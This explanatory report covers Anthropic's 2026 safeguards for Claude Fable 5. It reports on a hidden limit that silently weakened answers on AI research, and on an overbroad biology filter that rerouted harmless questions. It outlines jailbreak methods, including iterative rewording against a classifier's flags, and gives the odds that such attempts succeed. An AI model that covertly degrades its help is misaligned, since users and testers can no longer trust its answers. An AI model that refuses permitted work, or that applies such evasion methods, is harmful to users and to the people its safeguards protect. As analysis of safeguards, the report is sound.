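| Flagged request from a developer using the API | A weakened answer | A refusal with a reason, or an answer from another model if the developer has chosen that |
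| Harmless requests flagged by mistake | Very few, by Anthropic's account | More, at least at first |

Anthropic also invited users to report mistaken flags through its apps or an appeal form. It did not offer to tell customers which of their requests it had already weakened, though it probably could have, because Fable users had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. The new version had barely started when the US export-control order of 12 June took Fable offline.

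The change did not fully satisfy some critics. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed it but thought dropping the restriction entirely would be much better. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, had called the hidden version "categorically misaligned AI" in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. In a note added on 11 June, he praised the quick correction but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

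### What secrecy buys

Anthropic said in its apology that it hid the limit so it could release Fable quickly with few false positives. It explained that a hidden safeguard can be narrower, because people can probe a visible one and making it robust enough to withstand that takes time.

The argument for silent safeguards is sound but incomplete. An attacker learns from each visible block that one wording has failed, and some automated attacks need no other information. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method published by the UK AI Security Institute that repeatedly revises a prompt based on whether the classifier flags it. The method has found general-purpose prompts that get past Anthropic's classifiers.

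Suppose a rival rewords a forbidden request 20 times, and each wording has a separate 10 percent chance of getting past the classifier. If users are told about every block, the rival has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one full-strength answer and knowing which one it is. To lower that chance to 10 percent, the company would have to cut the classifier's miss rate from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent, which would normally produce many more false positives. If the limit is hidden, the rival still gets about two full-strength answers among the 20 but isn't told which ones they are.

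Hiding the limit helps less when the answers are easy to compare. A rival who wants faster code for an AI chip can generate 20 versions, time them, and keep the fastest. Much of the work Anthropic listed can be measured this way, so a determined laboratory might have lost little besides the cost of the extra attempts. One commenter on the LessWrong post expected Chinese developers to learn the pattern within hours, so the limit would work only on people without their resources. Another replied that someone who has never seen Mythos at full strength on AI research has nothing to compare the answers with. The second commenter has a point about long, open-ended projects, where each attempt is expensive and quality is hard to score.

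The visible version has had downsides for harmless users. It moved one LessWrong commenter to Opus 4.8 while they were asking Fable to check and repair possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The commenter thought the work was good and would not have noticed the switch without the notification.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that a visible limit is less disruptive than a hidden one, even if the visible limit affects ten times as many requests. A hidden limit on 0.03 percent of traffic can lead far more people to suspect interference whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd. On this view, Anthropic counted the requests it would weaken but not the people who would worry that theirs had been weakened.

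### Whether page 13 counts as disclosure

Anthropic's defenders have a reasonable case that the company did not intend to deceive people. The system card described the limit's purpose, methods and expected scale in its introduction, under the heading "Novel safeguards". A system card is a normal place for such information. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls system cards an important mechanism for public accountability. Outsiders found the passage within hours. Had Anthropic left it out, users would have had great difficulty detecting the limit from Fable's answers.

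However, most people read the launch announcement instead. In it, Anthropic said its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs". The announcement left out the fourth area, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out. Each statement was accurate about the safeguards it described, but a reader would probably conclude that Fable always notifies users. Users also couldn't ask Fable to explain the card, because doing so triggered a switch to Opus 4.8.

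The passage therefore disclosed the limit to the public, but researchers would have needed a notice with each weakened answer to know which ones to check, when to try another model or what to complain about. Without such notices, Anthropic would also have lost complaints that help it correct its classifiers, and it could have widened the limit later without anyone outside the company noticing.

### Relying on a model that may be holding back

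Anthropic expected Claude to "still respond helpfully" under the limit and did not say it would insert errors, so critics who called the limit "sabotage" overstated what the company described. Researchers can still run and test the code to see what it does. The danger is that someone might try a good idea with Fable's help, get a poor implementation, and wrongly conclude that the idea doesn't work.

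Hidden limits affect benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, more directly. For example, if Fable solves 80 percent of a set of tasks about training AI models at full strength and 50 percent when limited, a limit that applies to 30 percent of the tasks lowers its score to 71 percent. An outside tester can't tell whether that score comes from a weaker model or a restricted one. With visible fallbacks, the tester can count the flagged tasks and report them separately. Anthropic did this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming test on which Mythos 5 scored 88 percent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent. It reported that Fable had fallen back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9 percent of the trials.

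The limit was particularly awkward for safety researchers, because studying how models work inside, or how to train them to behave well, often resembles building them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of its author's friends in the field could tell whether their work would trigger the limit, which made them very hesitant to use Fable. This evidence comes from a handful of people on the first day, but their hesitation is what one would expect from careful researchers.

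*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* replies, fairly, that every AI company already weakens some answers invisibly through training. But trained habits are part of the model that everyone tests, while the hidden limit switched on only for some requests, so a test in one area revealed nothing about how the model would behave in another.

### When a hidden safeguard might be justified

Anthropic used visible fallbacks for biology and cybersecurity, where a missed request could do the most harm. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes this choice as puzzling if silent safeguards resist jailbreaks better, and gives the example of Fable pretending to search a piece of software for flaws and reporting none. An attacker would learn little from that. But the classifier would sometimes mistakenly flag an honest engineer, who would then believe that vulnerable software was safe. After a refusal,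 the engineer would at least know to look for help elsewhere.

Secrecy about how a safeguard works is much easier to defend. A company can keep its classifier's thresholds and training examples secret and still tell users when it has blocked them. It can also secretly monitor a suspicious account, because monitoring doesn't change the answers anyone relies on.

Silently weakening answers is probably easiest to justify when other evidence already ties an account to a serious attacker. Few innocent people would depend on that account's answers, and closing it might only prompt the attacker to open another. Anthropic said its main target was foreign adversaries, but its limit selected requests by subject, so it could affect anyone working on the same problems.

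Even a narrow exception needs some control from outside the team using it. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, warns that a company with these tools could apply them to one political party or one person, and that governments might press it to do so. Forethought also argues that the Fable limit plausibly conflicted with Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic tells Claude to make any shortfall in its help clear "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Anthropic could answer that the constitution governs what Claude chooses to do, not what Anthropic does to Claude, but users get the same weakened answer either way.

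Forethought therefore wants companies to apply such standards to the whole system, including its filters and any changes made while the model is running. It also proposes that companies publicly pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers to some requests, and that they prominently disclose any interventions they still use. A breach would be very hard for outsiders to detect, so the pledge would depend heavily on employees willing to report one.

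## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June and promised on 10 June to make its hidden limits on AI research visible. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic gives to vetted partners. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users worldwide lost access, whereas Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had blocked Grok only within their own borders. General access to Fable returned on 1 July.

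### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who had found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

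Accounts of what happened that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the jailbreak posed no serious risk and had refused to fix it, according to Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

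Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump personally approved the decision.

The administration had announced a much milder approach ten days earlier. In an executive order dated 2 June, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for the models most capable of hacking. Developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump added that nothing in that part of the order authorised compulsory licensing of new models. Commerce imposed its licence requirement under a different law, so it did not formally contradict the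 order. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government several times that Fable was coming, and that officials had not objected.

### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The order therefore applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as to a user in Paris, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. US citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept their access.

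Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals living in America. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). If Anthropic had built a check overnight that caught 99 percent of foreign nationals, and 10 million of them had tried to log in, the check would still have admitted 100,000 in breach of the order.

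### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but never nearly this broadly.

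He cited two provisions. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that what was already public about the models' hacking abilities provides a factual basis for that risk. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using the second provision to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

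It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay on the servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to control it.

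Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model through its answers should make access to the model one.

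*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better argument. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might count as technology. But that covers only some of Fable's answers. To justify banning all of them, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones, which was what the two sides disagreed about. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

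### Notice and appeal

Anthropic had at most about a day between the government's first approach and the order, and by its own account it had only 90 minutes. That evening, the company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

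The order would stand until Commerce revised or withdrew it in a further letter, but Lutnick also let Anthropic apply for a licence through a government website, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. He did not specify what Anthropic had to fix. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him what criteria he would use to restore access and who in the administration would decide. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had skipped the public notice that the law requires before Commerce controls an emerging technology.

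Customers had even less say than Anthropic. On 23 June one of them, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion is American but has employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later.

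### How access returned, and what customers lost

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the restrictions on Fable. Mythos 5 came back first because the government could check who was using it.

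OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to partners the government had approved. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable was back online the next day.

Customers had gone without Fable for almost three weeks, though they could still use Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for programs that called Fable automatically, including ones set to adopt the latest model. Switching those programs to another model could require rechecking contracts, data rules and the quality of the results. Fable had been on sale for only three days before it went offline, so few businesses can have depended on it heavily, although Legion told the court that the model was integral to its platform.

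The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more, because Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work, use Mythos models to find flaws in important software before attackers do. On 30 June many of these partners, including those abroad, were still waiting for access. Paying subscribers got Fable back, but they could use only up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it until 7 July, and after that they had to buy credits to use it.

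### The safety margin

Whether the jailbreak justified all this depends partly on what Fable's classifiers were meant to stop. Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups.

| Group | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing a working exploit, which professional testers also do | Block, until Anthropic can confirm who is asking |
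| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow, though some mistakes are expected |

The safety margin consists mostly of the blocked requests in the third group and some benign ones. Anthropic would prefer to answer all of these requests but blocks them as a precaution.

Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. It considers the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so a missed request could do more harm than before. The company expected the extra false positives to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities to the public.

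In a hypothetical example of the effect of a wider margin, a classifier gives each security request a danger score and blocks everything above a threshold. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request and lowers its score by one point.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Disguised harmful requests missed |
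|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 2% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 7% |

Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 stops about 6 more of every 100 plain harmful requests and 24 more of every 100 disguised ones. The margin therefore helps most against jailbreaks, but in this example it more than quadruples the number of harmless requests blocked.

Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor when the request gets past the classifier but lies within the margin, so the answer is very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable reported by 30 June as minor, including Amazon's.

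According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable by then. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that, according to Anthropic's own safety documents, the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that in later tests, in July, Fable held against every attack tried, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated cost of $14,000, while two rival models each broke for under $300.

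### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and Anthropic expects the answers in the remaining cases to be not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure doesn't show how well the classifier would stop other techniques.

The classifier flags programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how much more often.

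The new classifier probably added little safety if Anthropic's own tests are right. The company had found that Opus 4.8, which answers flagged requests, could identify the same flaws that Fable did in Amazon's report, so a blocked user can still find them. The classifier may still have been worth adding to get Fable back online.

Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the department's own researchers had undercut its reason for the order.

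### A proposed score for jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to rate the jailbreak's severity. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level if it seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

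| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have | Zero, by Anthropic's tests |
| Breadth | It works on many targets or kinds of attack | Probably low, since Anthropic calls it narrow |
| Ease of weaponization | It yields a working attack with little effort | Uncertain. In one case Fable wrote code that demonstrated an exploit |
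| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain it | Low if only Amazon had it, but CNAS reports that researchers at several companies had jailbroken Fable |

The first criterion, capability gain, is enough to score this jailbreak. A jailbreak that provides no gain is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

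That comparison shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but the same technique might have found harder ones if someone had tried it on harder software. A better test would apply the technique to flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparisons cover only the flaws Amazon reported.

The score also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to measure added risk, but it means a company can lower the severity of its own jailbreaks by pointing to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

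CNAS proposed a similar scale a few days earlier. It would rate a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it unlocks, how dangerous the answers are and how many people can obtain it. It would also consider whether the jailbreak still works in long conversations and in tasks the model carries out by itself. The main difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to do the scoring, while under Anthropic's draft the developer could be scoring a fault in its own product. The two agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and match the response to the result, from a simple patch to cutting off public access.

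### Whether the withdrawal was proportionate

The government has not made public most of the evidence behind its case. A senior official said that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to a Politico report relayed by We Got This Covered. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Another official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level, which would explain why Commerce restricted only Anthropic.

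Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, a person familiar with the matter told Albergotti, though Anthropic says the White House never raised this in the talks about Fable. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved, and officials suspected one of them of ties to China.

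These worries explain the order better than Amazon's report does. The vetted partners already had Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable was no reason to take Mythos from them. Suspicion about who was using Mythos was a reason, but it would have supported checking the partner list rather than taking Fable away from everyone.

Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. In her view, the researchers had got Fable to do what any defender needs from an AI model. Although Anthropic had chosen to share the report with her, she was one of the few outsiders who had read it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led an open letter asking the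 government to lift the order. The letter called such models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reports. The letter goes further than Anthropic, which says Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model.

Critics also suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection, but Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right.

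The best argument for acting first is that officials can reverse a suspension but not a large cyberattack. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless adds that frontier models are the kind of dual-use technology export controls are meant to govern. If officials honestly believed that Fable could now supply attacks nobody else could, a few days offline was a small loss, and they didn't have to trust Anthropic's confidence that it couldn't.

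But the central claim was easy to check. By Friday evening Anthropic had found that other public models could discover the flaws without any jailbreak, and the NSA could presumably have repeated that test over the weekend. In the meantime, Anthropic could have kept the rest of Fable running while widening the safety margin further or sending every security question to Opus 4.8. That would have inconvenienced programmers for a few days, but it would also have addressed the complaint officials made to Axios that the company hadn't taken the report seriously enough to fix the problem or pause access. On the evidence made public, a worldwide withdrawal lasting almost three weeks was out of proportion to this jailbreak, though Anthropic made a broad response more likely by refusing to take a smaller step.

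### What Anthropic agreed to share

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

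Anthropic said it would give government testers early access to any new model that is a real advance in an area relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards and help from its own staff. It would also tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and show them its reports on attackers before publication. It promised computing power for government research and joined the software-flaw clearinghouse that Trump had ordered on 2 June.

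Anthropic had offered some of this before, having worked with government testers for nearly two years. Most of the rest resembles the voluntary scheme in the executive order, except that if Anthropic stops cooperating, it now risks losing the ability to serve foreign customers without a licence. One person told Axios that the government had created "a de-facto licensing regime".

Anthropic also set up a round-the-clock team to watch for reports of serious jailbreaks, and a public programme where researchers can submit them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises the programme for letting researchers publish their findings and warn other companies, but notes that it pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity.

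Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to use outside assessments to block a dangerous model, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated the point when Fable returned, asking for laws that apply equally to every frontier developer.

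## The loosening of Claude Fable 5's biology filter

When Fable 5 came back online on 1 July 2026, it still had its original biology filter, which sent almost every biology question to a less capable model. On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the filter with a narrower one that it said cut these fallbacks by about 85 percent. The company made the change on its own initiative, and not in response to any single incident. It had said in June that it was starting with conservative safeguards and would improve them over time, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

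### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Anthropic says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The company's tests suggested that the model could also give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find anywhere else.

Harmless and dangerous work in biology often look alike. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning an attack can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research, and in June Anthropic did not have a filter that could reliably tell the two apart. It could have delayed Fable's release until it had one, which it estimates would have taken weeks or months. Instead it released the model with nearly all of biology blocked.

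The filter annoyed many users. Anthropic had promoted Fable as a tool for drug discovery, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash when people learned that the model would reroute questions about biological and chemical research. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, writes that the blocking became a running joke and that harmless requests set off the safeguards, stopping some sessions mid-task.

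### How Anthropic rebuilt the filter

The filter is a classifier that learns what to block from examples, which people label or generate according to written rules. Anthropic first revised these rules, which it calls the classifier's constitution, to describe permitted uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data that followed the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it "would still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research with both beneficial and harmful uses.

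Since the update, Fable itself has answered many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and biology coursework, and has helped clinicians more. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to Opus 5, which had by then become the fallback for biology. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

Anthropic says the new classifier is better at recognising subtle differences between benign and dual-use questions. A simpler way to reduce false positives is to keep the old classifier and raise the danger score at which it blocks, but it would then miss more harmful requests. In the bell-curve example from the previous section, harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3. Raising the threshold until the filter blocks 3 percent of harmless requests instead of 20 percent would increase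 the share of harmful requests it misses from 1.5 percent to 13 percent. To keep that share at 1.5 percent, retraining would have to widen the gap between the two averages from 3 points to about 4.

### What the 85 percent figure can show

A drop in fallbacks is almost no evidence of how many harmful requests the filter misses, because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose people ask a million biology questions, and 100 are harmful. The old filter wrongly blocks 20 percent of the harmless questions and catches 99 of the harmful ones. The new filter wrongly blocks 3 percent of the harmless questions. Fallbacks would drop from about 200,000 to about 30,000 no matter how many of the 100 harmful questions the new filter caught.

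| | Harmless questions blocked | Harmful questions blocked | Fall in total blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 199,980 | 99 | – |
| New filter, equally good at catching harm | 29,997 | 99 | 84.96% |
| New filter, slightly worse | 29,997 | 97 | 84.96% |
| New filter that catches no harm at all | 29,997 | 0 | 85.01% |

In the third row, three times as many harmful questions get through as before, but the fall in total blocks is the same to two decimal places. Total blocks would fall by about 85 percent even if the filter had stopped catching harmful questions altogether.

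The 85 percent figure is a better guide to how much trouble the filter causes users, although Anthropic has described it in two ways. In August it said that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85 percent across its products. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on 1 September, the figure refers only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August description also covers the research requests that Anthropic still means to block. If those had made up 10 percent of the old fallbacks and none had been let through, the rest would have had to fall by 94 percent to bring the total down by 85. Under either description the figure is an average, so a nurse may now hardly ever see a fallback while a virologist may see about as many as before.

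### Measuring what gets through

When Anthropic announced the update, it did not publish a false-negative rate for the new biology filter or name any outside organisation that had tested it. The Fable 5.1 system card, published on 1 September, didn't provide this information either. Anthropic says in the card that it kept the same biological safeguards for the new model. The card has sections on how much harmful cybersecurity work the cyber filter covers and how well that filter withstands attack, but no equivalent sections for biology.

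Outsiders have little independent evidence about how dangerous a missed request would be, either. Anthropic treats the model behind Fable 5.1 as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but concluded that it can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The LessWrong post *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with that conclusion but criticises the evidence. It points out that only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no third-party assessment of chemical and biological risk, though it arranged outside reviews of other risks.

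A company can't measure misses just by watching its traffic. In the example, the new filter lets through about 170,000 questions that the old one blocked, and in the slightly worse case two of them are harmful. If staff read 1,000 of these at random, they'd have about a 1 percent chance of seeing either harmful one.

The company has to write harmful test requests and run both filters on them. The sample-size formula in the section on GPT-4o's sycophantic update gives about 765 requests per filter for an 80 percent chance of telling a 1 percent miss rate from a 3 percent one. Both filters can share one set of requests, and the company would probably need fewer if it compared the two filters' results on each request.

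A fixed set of questions still can't show how well the filter resists people trying to get past it. In an earlier safety document, Anthropic called universal jailbreaks the most concerning attacks. Retraining could close an old jailbreak or open a new one, so skilled testers need to attack the new filter before it replaces the old one. Anthropic's bug bounty programme pays people for reporting weaknesses, but it mostly finds problems after release.

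The difference between catching 99 and 97 percent also affects the other safeguards. If someone keeps rewording a forbidden question and each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the filter will block 99 attempts on average before one succeeds. At 3 percent, it will block about 32. Anthropic's monitoring would then have about a third as many warnings that somebody was probing the filter.

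Outsiders can measure false positives much more easily than false negatives. In June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* estimated how often Fable's classifier blocked harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, with Opus 4.8 as a comparison. It warned that its results described only the day of the test, because Anthropic could adjust the classifier at any time. To measure false negatives the same way, an outsider would need a collection of dangerous questions and would have to send them to Anthropic from an account the company might close. Anthropic could publish a false-negative rate, or let an independent laboratory measure it, without revealing which requests get through.

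### Whether the filter is switched on

Testing a classifier is not enough if some traffic never passes through it. A week after the biology update, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its biology classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and talk to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewing the logs would have noticed the problem.

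Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That fits the assumption that harmful requests are very rare, but the search could have missed some, and paid contractors may not behave like the public.

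Anthropic had closed the gap before it launched Fable 5, so the lapse is not evidence that the August update was unsafe. But the company said the discovery made it more likely that it had similar problems it didn't know about. Before relying on a narrower filter, it would be sensible to send known test requests through every product and check that each one is blocked and logged.

### Starting strict and loosening later

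Launching Fable with a strict filter left biology users only slightly worse off than holding it back would have. They would have received answers from an Opus model either way, but the filter also meant interruptions. Programmers, lawyers and everyone else got the stronger model about two months sooner. One drawback is that attackers could begin studying Fable's safeguards in June, though they had less to gain from a small gap in the filter because so much of biology was blocked.

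The strict filter made Fable less useful to patients and clinicians than a narrower filter at launch would have. Fable was in general use with the original filter for about 40 days, not counting the weeks when the government order kept it offline. During that time, a patient who wanted help with a blood test, or a doctor checking a treatment, usually got the weaker model's answer. Anthropic did not publish how much worse those answers were. The difference was probably small for a simple question, but it could have mattered in a complicated case.

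Whether loosening was right depends heavily on the unpublished miss rate. In the example, the update spares about 170,000 harmless questions. If it also lets two more harmful ones through, it is worthwhile only if each harmful answer does less than 85,000 times as much damage as a needless fallback. If a fallback causes a user 10 cents' worth of trouble, the limit is $8,500 per harmful answer. If one harmful answer in a million contributes to a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of each is $1 million, and loosening is a very bad trade. It becomes a good trade if the chance is one in a billion, which lowers the expected cost to $1,000. Nobody can measure such small chances, but they don't matter if the new filter catches just as many harmful questions as the old one, because users then gain with no added risk.

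Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a good general argument for letting companies relax strict rules. Writing about Anthropic's risk thresholds in *Anthropic Risk Report*, he says a company that can never loosen its rules can't risk setting strict ones. He adds that the bar for relaxing a rule should be much higher than it is, especially when a company is about to do something the rule would hinder. The same reasoning applies to filters, so a company that launches with a strict filter should decide beforehand what catch rate a looser version must reach. Anthropic hasn't said whether it set such a rate for its biology filter.

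### The changes in Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, kept the August biology filter and came with a looser cybersecurity filter. Anyone can now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is mostly what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. Requests to write exploits, test a network by attacking it, or scan compiled programs for flaws still go to Opus models.

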